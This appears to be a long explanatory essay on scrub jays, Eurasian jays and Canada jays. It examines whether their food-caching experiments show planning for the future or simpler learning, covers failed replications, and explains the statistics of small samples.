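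Clayton and colleagues count this as short-term foresight because the jay expects to find a particular food when it searches. But the jay already wants to eat that food, which is consistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

### Knowing and remembering

Some psychologists doubt that the jays' searches involve memory for events at all. Zentall (2025) points out in *Episodic memory in animals?* that a person can know when and where the American founders signed the Declaration of Independence without remembering the event. Zentall suggests that the jays may have learned through training to keep their knowledge up to date. When it returns to its stores, a jay might know that the worms on the left are bad without thinking back to the day it stored them, much as a cook knows that the milk in the fridge has gone off.

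Zentall prefers to test animals on something they had no reason to memorise. In one test, pigeons first learned to peck a red light if they had just had food and a green light if they had not. Later, the lights appeared unexpectedly during a different task. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Their accuracy rose to over 80 per cent when food came after a signal that had always meant no food, or did not come after one that had always meant food. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information*, Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024) applied the same idea to another food-storing species of jay, and the birds recalled visual markers that had not mattered when they first saw them.

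These tests answer Zentall's objection better than the experiments with worms and peanuts do, but none of them can establish what the animal experiences. Davies and Clayton note that people fail some episodic-like tasks altogether, and that doing well on one kind of test does not necessarily predict doing well on another. This dispute matters less for understanding hoarding, because the jay returns to a tray with information about what it put there and how long ago, whether it remembers storing the food or merely knows these facts. An animal needs information like this to learn from what has become of its stores.

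### Spoiled worms and missing worms

A jay that looked ahead would stop hiding food that it expected to find spoiled. In 2005 Clayton, Dickinson and two colleagues tested whether jays do this. They gave the birds 15 minutes to hide as many wax worms and peanuts as they liked, then returned the tray the same afternoon on half of the trials and four days later on the rest. The peanuts were always intact. One group found fresh worms where it had hidden them, another found the worms gone, and a third found worms that the experimenters had made so unpalatable that the jays spat them out.

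The jays that found fresh worms went on hiding more worms than peanuts until the last trial. Those whose worms disappeared hid fewer each time and had almost stopped after five trials. Those that found foul worms learned faster: after two trials they were hiding fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had nearly stopped hiding worms. They still preferred worms as food, eating them almost exclusively when they could choose between fresh worms and peanuts. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the jays learned more slowly from missing worms because a jay that finds nothing may have lost its worm to a thief or forgotten where it put it, whereas finding a foul worm is unambiguous.

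These results rule out a programme that makes a jay store whatever it likes to eat regardless of what happens to the food afterwards. Not every hoarder learns this way, however. Clayton and colleagues cite a study in which rats kept storing food in places where it regularly spoiled or disappeared, even though they returned after only 45 minutes.

Ordinary reward and punishment cannot easily explain the jays' change of habit, because the gap between hiding and recovery was 4 hours on some trials and 100 hours on others. When the experimenters repeated the test with a constant gap of two days, the jays again stored far fewer worms after two trials. One possible explanation is mnemonic association, in which the foul taste reminds the jay of hiding the worm and so links the two events despite the delay. Another is a form of foresight, in which the jay, when it next has worms to hide, remembers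 how the last ones turned out and decides not to store more. Clayton and colleagues lean towards foresight in their review but say these data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Jays also learn about places. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) gave jays two places to store food and let them recover it from only one. The birds quickly learned to use that one. They learned just as quickly when they had to choose between two successive occasions for storing. In one comparison, which Brea and colleagues reproduce, jays stopped hiding food in their preferred tray after finding it pilfered, while jays that recovered their food from the same tray kept using it. Each group had four birds.

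When de Kort and colleagues added a third place, where the jays had never found any food, the birds avoided the pilfered place but used the other two equally. They had apparently learned to avoid the pilfered place, but not to prefer the rewarded one. This looks more like a weakened tendency to store in the pilfered place than a comparison of what each place would yield, since a jay that expected to find food in the rewarded place had a reason to prefer it. But a jay with foresight might have considered any place without a history of theft good enough.

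The risk of theft by other jays also affects how scrub jays store food. When another jay is watching, they hide most of their food in the shade, far from the onlooker or behind a barrier, but still put a fifth to a quarter of it in exposed places. They lose these preferences when alone. Three hours later, with the onlooker gone, they move the exposed items to new sites, but they do this far less if nobody watched them hide the food. In a 2001 study by Nathan Emery and Clayton, only jays that had stolen from other birds moved much food. Clayton and colleagues argue that this behavior cannot be innate, since the inexperienced birds would then have done it too, and that the jays cannot have learned it from reward, because they never had the chance to recover the food they had moved. They conclude that the birds foresaw the theft. But raiding caches may have changed how these jays reacted to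 an onlooker without leading them to imagine a raid on their own food.

### How long until the food comes back

The jays that Thom and Clayton tested showed no sign of caring how soon they could recover their food, though one might expect them to if they think about recovery when they hide it. This was true whether they could choose between trays or had only one. In a further condition the tray came back after 7 minutes but stayed for only 100 minutes, and the jays hid 5.45 worms on average, about as many as when they had longer to recover them. By contrast, Thom and Clayton note that rats and pigeons typically wait no more than a few seconds for a larger reward when they could have a smaller one now.

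The jays in the 2005 experiment needed only two trials to learn about foul worms, but Thom and Clayton detected no learning after eight rounds with the three trays. Learning from results could explain the difference. All three trays returned the jays' own worms, so as long as the worms were still good to eat, no recovery gave the birds a reason to change. Thom and Clayton suggest instead that jays may foresee only the near future and act on a simple urge to store when recovery is further off. They call this speculative and know of no evidence that scrub jays can tell how far ahead a recovery will be.

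### A pattern of brain activity for each cache

Mnemonic association works only if recovering a worm brings back the memory of hiding that particular worm. Recordings from chickadees' brains suggest how this might happen. Selmaan Chettih, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a black-capped chickadee hid a seed, a small set of cells in its hippocampus fired briefly in a pattern unique to that event, which they called a barcode. The same barcode briefly reappeared when the bird retrieved that seed.

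Place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, were active at the same time as the barcodes. Two caches close together produced similar activity in the place cells but unrelated barcodes, so the barcode seems to mark the event and not just the location. A brain that labels each cache separately could remember thousands of them without mixing them up. The barcode could also support mnemonic association by providing a signal at recovery that picks out one earlier act of hiding. Barcodes appeared both when the birds hid food and when they retrieved it, so they are evidence of recall, but we can't tell from them whether a bird pictures the retrieval while it is still hiding the seed.

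Chickadees' behaviour also suggests that they can use the same memory in different ways. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that they avoid sites that already hold food when they are caching but seek them out when they are retrieving. They also remember which sites they have already checked. Memory does not guide every choice, because the birds also search opportunistically and favour some parts of the arena whether or not they have hidden food there. Davies and Clayton caution that a bird's memory of an event may hold less than a person's, because the bird hippocampus seems to lack the rich input that the mammalian one gets from brain areas that combine several senses.

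## Do scrub jays store food for tomorrow's needs?

A jay that has dug up foul worms may stop hiding worms because the bad taste weakened a habit, without any thought of its next meal. Better evidence of foresight would come from a jay that stores food sensibly before it has ever recovered any, or one that hides food it doesn't want now because it will want it later. In 2007 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson of the University of Cambridge, with colleagues, published one experiment of each sort on western scrub-jays. A study of Eurasian jays followed in 2011. The experimenters concluded in all three studies that the birds had provided for a future need, but each result also has a simpler explanation, which differs between the studies.

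### Two rooms and one evening

Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) gave eight jays six days to learn what to expect from two compartments of a cage. Each bird began the day in one compartment or the other, alternating daily, so it spent three mornings in each. One compartment always held breakfast, and the other held no food for the first two hours. For the rest of the day the birds could eat freely, but they were given only powdered food, which jays cannot hide.

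On the sixth evening, after the jays had eaten, they got whole pine nuts and for the first time could go into both compartments and hide food in trays of sand. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people deal with time, they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment where they had not been given breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

A paired t-test compares the average difference between the two compartments with how much that difference varied from bird to bird. The test gave t = 3.01 with 7 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.02. If jays had no preference, a difference this large in either direction would turn up in about one experiment in fifty. The size of the effect is much less certain, as expected with eight birds. These results imply that the difference had a standard deviation of about 10 items, and that the true average could plausibly be anywhere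 from about 2 to 19 items.

The jays had never hidden food in either compartment before that evening, so they had never gone back and found any. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) state in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* that the jays could cache only once in the whole experiment. Clayton, a co-author, helped run the original study. Some later accounts get this wrong. Zentall, for example, describes jays that cached food every night before spending the next morning in one of the compartments. If they had done so, they could have learned from the results.

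### Peanuts in one room, kibble in the other

A jay might have stored more nuts in the bare compartment without thinking about breakfast. It had been hungry there three times, and returning to a place where it has been hungry may make an animal hungry again. Scrub jays cache more when they are hungry than when they are full, so the bird may have been responding to hunger it felt that evening.

Raby and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment, in which the jays got breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. After several days of alternating between them, the birds had one chance to hide both foods in both places. They tended to put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment, as Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* also reported.

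An association between a room and hunger cannot explain this pattern, because both rooms had been equally good places to wake up in. However, the experiment is weaker evidence about future need than the breakfast experiment, which left the hunger explanation open. In the breakfast experiment, a jay that woke up in the room with no food would need the nuts it had hidden there. In the experiment with two foods, a jay that wakes up in a room full of peanuts can eat those, and the kibble it hid the night before only makes its breakfast more varied, so the result relies on jays caring about variety.

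### The case for foresight

Raby and colleagues compared their result with earlier work in which animals seemed to prepare for the future. Rats and pigeons can solve some tasks by keeping in mind what they are about to do, but only over very short periods. Apes had saved tools for later use, and jays had stopped storing worms that would have gone bad by the time they came back for them. Raby and colleagues pointed out that in such studies, either the experimenters had not shown that the animal was acting for a future need it did not yet feel, or they had repeatedly rewarded the preparatory act beforehand.

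The breakfast experiment avoids both weaknesses. The jays were not hungry when they hid the nuts, they would not need them until the next morning, and they had never gained anything by hiding food in that compartment. Raby and colleagues concluded that scrub jays can spontaneously plan for the next day, whatever their appetite at the time. If they are right, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that only humans can plan this way, is wrong.

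They defended this conclusion in a commentary published alongside the 2007 article by Suddendorf and Corballis. They mainly objected that mental time travel, as Suddendorf and Corballis describe it, includes the feeling of projecting oneself into the future, which no experiment can detect in an animal that doesn't talk. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis at least makes a prediction about behaviour. When Raby and colleagues tested it, the jays did what, according to the hypothesis, an animal cannot do.

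Raby and colleagues did not claim to know how the jays provided for the next morning. A jay might simply know that a certain compartment never has breakfast, or it might imagine waking up hungry there. The researchers think that no test can separate these possibilities, and that the difference may matter little for planning. They give the example of a person drawing up a seating plan for a dinner, who can work out who should sit next to whom without imagining being at the table. Their claim is therefore about foresight in the ordinary sense, whatever it feels like for a jay to represent the morning.

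The research on the jays' memory gives the claim some indirect support, because a jay that expects to find no food in a room tomorrow has to draw on what happened there on earlier mornings. Amodio and colleagues add that planning and memory for events develop along the same course in young children. In National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, the science writer Ed Yong took the experiment to show that jays share the human ability to travel mentally in time, a stronger claim than Raby and colleagues made in their commentary.

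### Storing food where it has been scarce

According to Raby and colleagues, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth regarded their study as the first unambiguous example of planning in an animal. She also proposed the main alternative explanation for the results, which Amodio and colleagues call the Compensatory Caching Hypothesis. On this account, a jay tends to hide a food in places where it has not been finding that food. This evens out the supply, but the bird doesn't need to expect a future visit to any of the places, because it responds only to where food has been.

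Natural selection might favour such a tendency. Shettleworth argues that an animal that stores several kinds of food does well to spread each kind as widely as possible, since some thieves will raid only one kind. Field workers watching American crows at walnut trees never saw one hide a nut near the trees, and some crows carried their nuts as far as two kilometres. Amodio and colleagues say this supports the hypothesis to some extent. It is not strong support, because a crow would also do well to leave the tree simply to get away from the other animals collecting nuts there.

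Amodio and colleagues also suggest how the tendency might work. A jay gives each place a weight for each kind of food and stores more of that food where the weight is higher. The weights begin equal, but whenever the jay comes across a food in some place, that place's weight for that food falls relative to the others. Robert Hampton and David Sherry had earlier proposed something similar for black-capped chickadees, which may choose where to store again according to how likely they are to recover food hidden there.

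Some invented numbers show how such a rule would act on Raby's jays. Let each compartment start with a weight of 1 for pine nuts, and let every morning with food in a compartment cut its weight by 30 per cent. After three mornings the breakfast compartment has a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the bare compartment still has a weight of 1. A jay that divides its nuts in proportion to the weights puts this share in the bare compartment:

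1 / (1 + 0.34) = about 0.75

The real jays also hid 75 per cent of their items there (16.3 of every 21.7). The 30 per cent in the example was chosen to produce that match, so the match is no evidence that jays follow the rule. It shows only that a bird could produce the result without representing the next morning. The rule works just as well for the two foods. It gives peanuts less weight in the peanut compartment and kibble less weight in the kibble compartment, so the jay stores each food where it hasn't been eating it.

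The experiment's design makes the two explanations hard to separate. Each compartment always offered the same thing, so the one that had been bare in the past would also be bare the next morning. A jay would choose the same compartment whether it was responding to past shortage or anticipating a future one. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a setup in which the place with the least food so far will have food the next morning.

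### Is a specialised skill still foresight?

Before compensatory caching was described in this detail, Suddendorf and Corballis had a more general doubt about such tests. They imagined one for scrub-jays and remarked that the birds could pass it through "predispositions and specific learning algorithms". Behaviour limited to one species and one activity doesn't show the flexibility they look for. Shettleworth raised the same question in her commentary, where she thought it remained to be seen whether the study had revealed a general ability or a previously unknown learning adaptation confined to storing food.

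Rats show learning of this narrow kind. Suddendorf and Corballis note that even after thousands of trials, rats may fail to connect a signal with a reward that comes a few seconds later if nothing fills the gap. Yet a rat that falls ill hours after a meal will avoid the taste of what it ate, though it does not connect the illness with a sight or a sound. Natural selection seems to have produced this ability to deal with one recurring danger, poisonous food. A jay's ancestors had a recurring need for food in the right places at the right times, and selection may have given them an equally narrow solution.

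Raby and colleagues replied that this standard is unfair. Most animal behavior comes from a mixture of predisposition and learning, as does human language, which Suddendorf and Corballis treat as the clearest evidence of mental time travel. Caching develops predictably as a jay grows up, but so does a child's awareness of itself and of other people's minds, and nobody doubts that the child has this awareness because it develops predictably.

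The reply works against the demand that foresight must have nothing to do with a species' typical behaviour, since a jay that could foresee only breakfast would still be foreseeing it. But it doesn't answer the compensatory caching objection, which is that the jays may have been responding to three past mornings and not to the one ahead, whether or not their skill is narrow or inherited. Neither arguments about fair standards nor Raby's data can settle that.

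### Hiding a food it does not want

Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly, using specific satiety to make jays' appetites at recovery differ from their appetites at caching. Each jay ate its fill of either peanuts or kibble and then could hide both. Before it could recover them, it ate its fill of the other food. Each jay went through this three times.

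Take a jay that filled up on peanuts before caching and on kibble before recovery. At dusk, so to speak, it wants kibble, but when it comes back to its stores it will want peanuts. Thom and Clayton describe what happened on each trial:

- On trial 1 the birds followed their present appetite. They hid fewer items of the food they had just eaten, which in this example means fewer peanuts.
- On trial 2 they switched, and hid the food that they would want at recovery, although they were full of it at the time.
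- On trial 3 they again hid the food they would want later.

The first trial does not count against foresight, because no jay could yet know that it would be full of kibble when its caches were returned. Even a bird that always planned ahead would have had no better guide than its present appetite. After one round, the jays knew the order of events. Thom and Clayton conclude that the jays' caching depends partly on "prospective cognition", because birds that store food according to a predicted appetite must in some way represent the consequences of what they store.

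But by trial 2 the jays had also recovered their caches once, which Raby's jays never did. Mnemonic association, the other main alternative to foresight, could therefore also explain the result. Like the experiments, this explanation came largely from Cambridge, and Dickinson, who worked on both of the 2007 studies, helped formulate it.

### Learning at the moment of recovery

The mnemonic association hypothesis, as Amodio and colleagues describe it, fits the example well. A jay full of kibble returns to its stores and finds some kibble, which it doesn't much want, and a few peanuts, which it does. Seeing or tasting a peanut reminds the jay of hiding it, and the pleasure of eating it attaches to the act of hiding a peanut in that tray at that stage of the day. When the jay next has peanuts and a tray, it is more inclined to hide them there again. It is still full of peanuts, but the stronger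 inclination to hide them now outweighs this.

A jay that plans ahead and a jay that learns by mnemonic association both need to remember what they hid, where and when, but they use that memory at different times. The planning jay uses it while caching, to work out what it will want. The other jay uses it while eating, and by the time it caches again it has only a stronger or weaker tendency to hide each food.

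The switch was perhaps surprisingly fast for learning of this kind. In the earlier example of the jay, the stump and the wall, a bird with a simple learning rule needed eight bad mornings to change its habit, while Correia's jays needed one recovery. But jays learned about foul worms after two trials, so a fast change is not unusual for them. A single very good or very bad result might be enough if each recovered item is clearly linked to the act of hiding it.

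Correia's design does not separate the two explanations, because at the first recovery the jays both learned what their appetite would be and were rewarded for having hidden the right food. If they had learned the order of the meals without having any food to recover, a switch on their first chance to cache could not have come from mnemonic association.

### Did the jays prefer the food they would want?

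According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, a 2019 review, Suddendorf and Corballis went on to argue in 2008 that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, so the data did not show that they anticipated a future desire. Six years later, Thom and Clayton still described the birds as switching to the food they would want.

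Both descriptions could be fair, because Correia and colleagues compared separate groups of birds, not the same birds under different conditions. As an invented example, suppose that jays full of peanuts when they cache and full of kibble when they recover the food hide 5 peanuts and 5 pieces of kibble, while jays full of peanuts both times hide 2 peanuts and 8 pieces of kibble. The coming change of appetite has raised the number of peanuts from 2 to 5, so an experimenter could reasonably say that the first group had overcome their present appetite. But that group hid equal amounts of both foods, so a critic could just as reasonably say that they did not choose the food they were going to want.

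If the disagreement is of this kind, the experiment shows that jays allow for a later appetite to some extent, but not that the later appetite overrides the current one. There is no reason to expect even an animal that plans to ignore its current appetite completely. Suddendorf and Corballis themselves mention that people who shop when hungry buy more treats than they otherwise would, and nobody concludes that these shoppers don't know they will be less hungry after dinner. The criticism still matters for the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because a bird that only weakens its preference for kibble gives much less striking evidence against it than one that hides mostly peanuts while full of them.

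### Two future appetites at once

Lucy Cheke and Clayton returned to specific satiety with Eurasian jays, which live on stored food through much of the winter. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires* (2011), they report that these birds can distinguish two future desires and plan for each, even though their appetite when caching conflicts with those desires. They argue that the results answer criticisms of the earlier work.

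Providing for two future occasions is harder than providing for one. For example, a jay that is full of peanuts might be able to hide food in a red tray, which it will get back when it is again full of peanuts, and a blue tray, which it will get back when it is full of kibble. Its present appetite favours hiding kibble in both trays, while a general change of taste, such as a growing liking for hidden peanuts, would favour peanuts in both. The bird does best with kibble in the red tray and peanuts in the blue one, so it has to match each food to the occasion on which it will eat it.

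Each bird in this study also served as its own comparison. With separate groups, a difference in what they store may come from differences between the birds, which a test with few birds cannot average out. When the same bird stores one food for one occasion and a different food for another, its tastes and general eagerness to cache are the same in both cases.

The design does not rule out mnemonic association. Amodio and colleagues argue that in this experiment, as in Correia's, the jays could have repeated in later rounds whatever had given the better result at the first recovery. Finding a peanut in the blue tray would have to strengthen hiding peanuts in that tray but not in the red one. A jay that remembers what it hid and where has the information needed to learn this. The second future need makes the task more demanding, but mnemonic association can still explain the result with a second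 association.

Cheke and Clayton suggest a way that associative learning and thinking about the future could work together. For example, when a jay recovers its stores, it might learn which food it lacked, then use that knowledge later when deciding what to hide. People often plan this way. Someone who ran out of water on one walk takes more on the next, having both learned from the result and thought ahead.

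### Which explanation covers which experiment

This table includes two experiments from the previous section, in which jays stopped storing worms that turned out to be foul or missing and avoided a tray from which their food had disappeared.

| Experiment | Foresight | Compensatory caching | Mnemonic association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raby and colleagues: breakfast or no breakfast | Yes | Yes | No, the birds had never cached there |
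| Raby and colleagues: peanuts or kibble | Yes | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Correia and colleagues: one later appetite | Yes | No, the birds' appetite changed, not the places | Yes, from trial 2 |
| Cheke and Clayton: two later appetites | Yes | No, for the same reason | Yes, after the first recovery |
| Clayton and colleagues: foul or missing worms | Yes | No | Yes |
| de Kort and colleagues: a pilfered tray | Yes | No, it predicts more caching there | Yes |

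Foresight is the only explanation that accounts for every result in the table by itself. Compensatory caching alone cannot explain why a jay would hide food it has just eaten its fill of, and mnemonic association alone cannot explain a jay's first caches. Amodio and colleagues point out that the two together account for all the published caching results, and that one bird could have both tendencies.

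Whether one explanation is better than two depends on what each has to assume. Foresight cannot explain all of a jay's hoarding, even if it looks like the simpler account of the results in the table, because jays also hide stones and keep hiding food that they never get back. They must already have some inherited tendency to cache, and a preference for places with little food would be a modest addition to it. Mnemonic association requires a memory that jays are known to have, while foresight requires both that memory and the ability to use it to predict.

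Combining the two explanations also creates a problem, as the last row shows. Compensatory caching should attract a jay to a place where it has found little food, such as a pilfered tray, but the jays avoided it. Mnemonic association predicts this avoidance, so a jay with both tendencies must be both drawn to an empty tray and put off by it. The explanations can be reconciled if the bird distinguishes a place that never had food from a place where its own food went missing, which a jay that remembers its caches could do. But anyone who combines them should say in advance which tendency is stronger in which circumstances, or the combination will fit any result.

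The foresight explanation has a similar weakness, because it could easily be fitted to many outcomes by changing what the jay is assumed to know. It fits the first trial of Correia's experiment, when the birds followed their appetite, and the later trials, when they didn't. It has done less well where it makes a clearer prediction, as in the tests of whether jays prefer a place that has always returned their food, or a shorter wait for it.

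None of these experiments combines the strengths of the others. Raby's jays had no earlier caches to learn from, but the room that would have no food was the same one that had lacked it before. Correia's jays and the Eurasian jays wanted one food when storing and another later, but they could have learned from recovering earlier caches. Together, the studies show that jays store food in ways that suit their future needs, but leave open whether the birds do this by thinking about the next morning.

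Evidence from other jays is mixed. Davies and colleagues, in their 2024 study of memory in Eurasian jays, cite the experiment with two appetites as evidence that the species plans for future needs. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that Raby's result did not replicate in Canada jays. It also reports that when Amodio and colleagues gave Eurasian jays a task for which foresight and compensatory caching predict opposite patterns, the birds' caching matched neither pattern.

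## Have the jay findings been reproduced?

In 2021 two research teams published tests modelled on the 2007 breakfast experiment by Raby and colleagues, and neither found the same result. Both teams tested other species of jay, whereas the original experiment used eight scrub-jays in one laboratory. When the original was published, the science journalist Susan Milius wrote that it might be the strongest evidence yet that animals plan ahead.

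### Canada jays store food where they have been fed

Canada jays live all year in the boreal forest of North America and get through the winter on stored food. In *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested six wild-caught adults with the scrub-jay procedure. Over four weeks they ran the breakfast test three times and the test with two foods once. A jay storing food for its next breakfast should favour the compartment where it gets none, as the scrub-jays did. The Canada jays instead stored their food where there was usually food already.

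This result counts equally against compensatory caching and foresight, since both predict more food in the bare compartment. Mnemonic association doesn't explain it easily either, because on the first run the birds had never recovered food from either place. They may have liked storing food where they were used to eating, or disliked spending time where they had gone hungry. Martin and colleagues concluded that researchers should re-evaluate "complex cognition" as an explanation of caching in jays.

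In the doctoral thesis *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds chose conifers as storage sites, changed how they defended their caches according to the risk of theft, and adjusted the mix of nutrients they stored towards particular targets. They failed only when they had to prepare for a shortage a short time ahead. One possible reason is that the species stores food in autumn to eat months later, and also feeds stored food to its young, so selection may have given it habits that help it through the winter but don't prepare it for the next day. If so, the Canada jays' failure is weak evidence about scrub-jays, but it would also mean that a bird can store food sensibly without being able to plan for tomorrow.

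### Separating past shortage from future shortage

In Raby's design, the compartment that had lacked food was also the one that would lack it the next day, so foresight and compensatory caching predicted the same choice. Amodio and colleagues changed the schedule so that the two explanations predicted opposite choices. Their Eurasian jays visited three compartments in a fixed order, one each morning for nine days, returning to each compartment every third day. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts.

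Because three is an odd number, the food in each compartment switched from one visit to the next. After three visits, the food due next was therefore always the one the bird had found there less often. The table shows this for a bird that started with peanuts.

| Compartment | Food on past visits | Food due next | Compensatory caching favours storing | Foresight favours storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
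| 1 (days 1, 4, 7) | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias (day 10) | macadamias | peanuts |
| 2 (days 2, 5, 8) | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts (day 11) | peanuts | macadamias |
| 3 (days 3, 6, 9) | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias (day 12) | macadamias | peanuts |

About three hours after the last visit, each bird got 25 whole peanuts and 25 macadamia halves and had 15 minutes to hide them in any of the three compartments. Amodio and colleagues also considered that a bird might plan only one day ahead, in which case it would store peanuts in compartment 1 and nothing in the other two.

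The foresight prediction holds only if the jay has worked out, after seeing each compartment three times, that the compartment's food alternates. A jay that planned ahead but had learned only that compartment 1 usually has peanuts would expect peanuts there again and store macadamias, just as a compensatory cacher would. So the jays might still have been planning if they had produced the compensatory pattern, but they produced neither pattern.

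### What the six birds hid

Six of the nine jays in the colony reached the test. Two would not eat both powdered foods, and the experimenters stopped testing a third because it was agitated. One of the six (Quito) hid nothing and another (Wellington) hid a single peanut. Caracas hid 28 peanuts, with 8, 11 and 9 in the three compartments, and no macadamias. The six birds hid 62 items in total, so Caracas supplied almost half of the data.

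Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of how the birds might have distributed their food. In some models, the rate of hiding depended on the bird, the food, the compartment or a combination of these. Others imposed the patterns that foresight or compensatory caching predicts. For each model they calculated a posterior probability, which is the probability that the model is right given the data, assuming that one of the 13 is right.

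A smaller invented case shows how this works. A jay hides six nuts in two compartments, three in each. If the jay has no preference, each nut is like a coin toss, and a three-three split has a probability of 20/64, or about 0.31. A second model allows the jay any degree of preference for either side, with all degrees equally likely. Under that model all seven possible splits are equally likely, so this one has a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14. If we thought the two models equally likely at the start, their posterior probabilities are

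no preference: 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.14) = about 0.69

some preference: 0.14 / (0.31 + 0.14) = about 0.31

If the jay had put all six nuts on one side, the model with a preference would have come out at about 0.90. A model that allows many patterns gives each one less probability, so it does worse than a simple model whenever the simple one fits well enough.

In the real experiment, the winning model had a posterior probability of 0.997. In this model, each bird had its own taste for peanuts or macadamias and spread whatever it stored without regard to compartment. The best foresight model had a probability of 0.0014, and compensatory caching 0.00001. The counts were therefore about 700 times as probable under the winning model as under foresight. These probabilities compare only the models on the list, so they don't mean that there is a 0.14 per cent chance that jays can plan.

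The gap between foresight and compensatory caching also looks large, about 140 to 1, but it came from one bird, Lisbon. Lisbon hid five of its seven items in compartment 1, exactly as foresight predicts. When Amodio and colleagues left Lisbon out, the value for foresight fell to 0.00008 and the value for compensatory caching rose to 0.0002.

### A simpler test with an empty bowl

Amodio and colleagues suspected that keeping track of two foods in three compartments had been too hard, so in 2018 they ran a second experiment with one food. Each jay found its preferred food one day and an empty bowl the next, and each compartment was used every third day, as before. This time they preregistered the study, publicly recording their plans before the test began. Six birds completed it, five of them from the first experiment.

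Three birds had found food on day 1. For them, compartment 2 had held food on only one of three visits but would hold it on the next. Compensatory caching therefore predicts that they would hide more nuts there, while foresight predicts fewer. Each bird split its nuts among the three compartments as evenly as possible. One hid 3, 2 and 2, another 8, 7 and 7, and the third 9, 8 and 8.

The other three birds had started with an empty bowl, so for them compartment 2 had held food twice and would be empty next time. If they were planning ahead, they should have stored the most there, but they put only 4 of their 26 items in it. In compartments 1, 2 and 3, one bird hid 1, 0 and 1 items, another hid 6, 3 and 7, and Lisbon hid 0, 1 and 7. Lisbon's choices in the first experiment had looked like foresight.

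Even spreading had a posterior probability of 0.72, compensatory caching 0.16 and foresight 0.002. The evidence against compensatory caching is much weaker here than in the first experiment. Even spreading is only 4.5 times as probable, so anyone who began by thinking compensatory caching five times as likely as even spreading could still slightly favour it. The evidence against foresight is far stronger, with even spreading about 360 times as probable. Most of that evidence must come from the birds that began with an empty bowl, because the other three hardly distinguished between the compartments.

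### Do the failures count against the scrub-jay result?

Amodio and colleagues list several differences between their study and Raby's that could explain the conflicting results, though some are more convincing than others. They do not claim to have refuted Raby's experiment.

The schedule is the most obvious possible explanation for the jays' poor performance, because what the Eurasian jays found in each compartment kept changing. Wild Eurasian jays store mainly acorns, and oaks don't go from having acorns to having none in three days, so the birds may have had no reason to be good at this kind of task. But Amodio and colleagues point out that neither hypothesis includes a limit on how much a jay can keep track of. If the task was too complicated, supporters of foresight need to state, before the next experiment, how complicated a task jays can handle.

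The Eurasian jays also had less time to learn. In both studies the birds visited each compartment three times, but Raby's jays stayed for two hours each morning, with or without breakfast, or six hours per compartment in total. The Eurasian jays stayed for 15 minutes at a time, or 45 minutes in total. Longer visits might have taught them more, though Amodio and colleagues chose short trials partly because they feared the birds would lose interest.

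The short visits also made an empty bowl matter less. The experimenters took away the birds' normal food about an hour and a half before each trial, and a jay that found no food was back in the aviary 15 minutes later, where it could eat freely. Raby's jays woke up in the compartment and waited two hours for food. Even a Eurasian jay that understood its schedule might not have bothered to store food for so short a wait. This objection seems stronger than the one about complexity, and it applies to both experiments.

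The birds were also housed differently. Raby's scrub-jays lived in pairs, and only the bird being tested could enter the compartments. The Eurasian jays lived as a group and could see others going into the same compartments. Amodio and colleagues don't say how this would have affected caching, but a jay that expects others to enter might treat all three compartments as equally open to theft and spread its food evenly.

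The objections about schedule and short visits do not apply to the Canada jay study, because Martin and colleagues used the scrub-jay procedure. The remaining possible explanations for its results are the difference in species, the birds' earlier lives in the wild, and the small number tested.

### How many birds would it take?

The fewer birds an experiment has, the larger the average difference must be to count as significant. In a paired t-test like Raby's, it must be at least 0.84 standard deviations with eight birds, or 1.05 with six, to reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold. Raby's difference was about 1.06 standard deviations, so six Canada jays with the same average and spread as the scrub-jays would only just have given a significant result. Since chance pushes a sample's result below the true value about as often as above it, an experiment with six birds would miss an effect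 of that size nearly half the time. Running the breakfast test three times per bird would have helped somewhat.

Brea and colleagues reached a similar figure by simulating 28 published experiments on caching birds. Their simulated jays learn from results but do not plan. When the simulations used as many birds as the real experiments had, an average of 48 to 55 per cent of the simulations reproduced the significance level of the most relevant statistical tests. With ten times as many birds, they reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the most significant tests. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few to reproduce the breakfast result in Canada jays.

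A failed repetition of so small an experiment should therefore change our minds only a little. Suppose that a repetition detects a real effect half the time, and that when there is no effect it wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time. A failure then has a probability of 0.5 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it isn't. Someone who thought the effect three times as likely to be real as not would adjust the odds like this:

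3 × (0.5 / 0.95) = about 1.6

They would still think it more likely than not that the effect was real, but less confidently.

The Canada jays, however, preferred the other compartment, and a small sample explains a missing preference much better than a reversed one. If Canada jays really tended to store food in the bare compartment, six of them would often show no clear preference but would rarely show a clear preference for the other compartment.

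The same arithmetic also weakens the positive results. If experiments of this size detect real effects only about half the time, those that reached significance did so partly by luck and will tend to overestimate the size of the effect. Brea and colleagues fitted their model to the published results, so any exaggeration in those results carries over into their estimate. They also had to fit each experiment separately, because the model could not match the variation between experiments with a single set of values for all 28. They suggest that the season or some other unobserved influence may have caused this variation. If so, a repetition at another time of year might come out differently even with enough birds.

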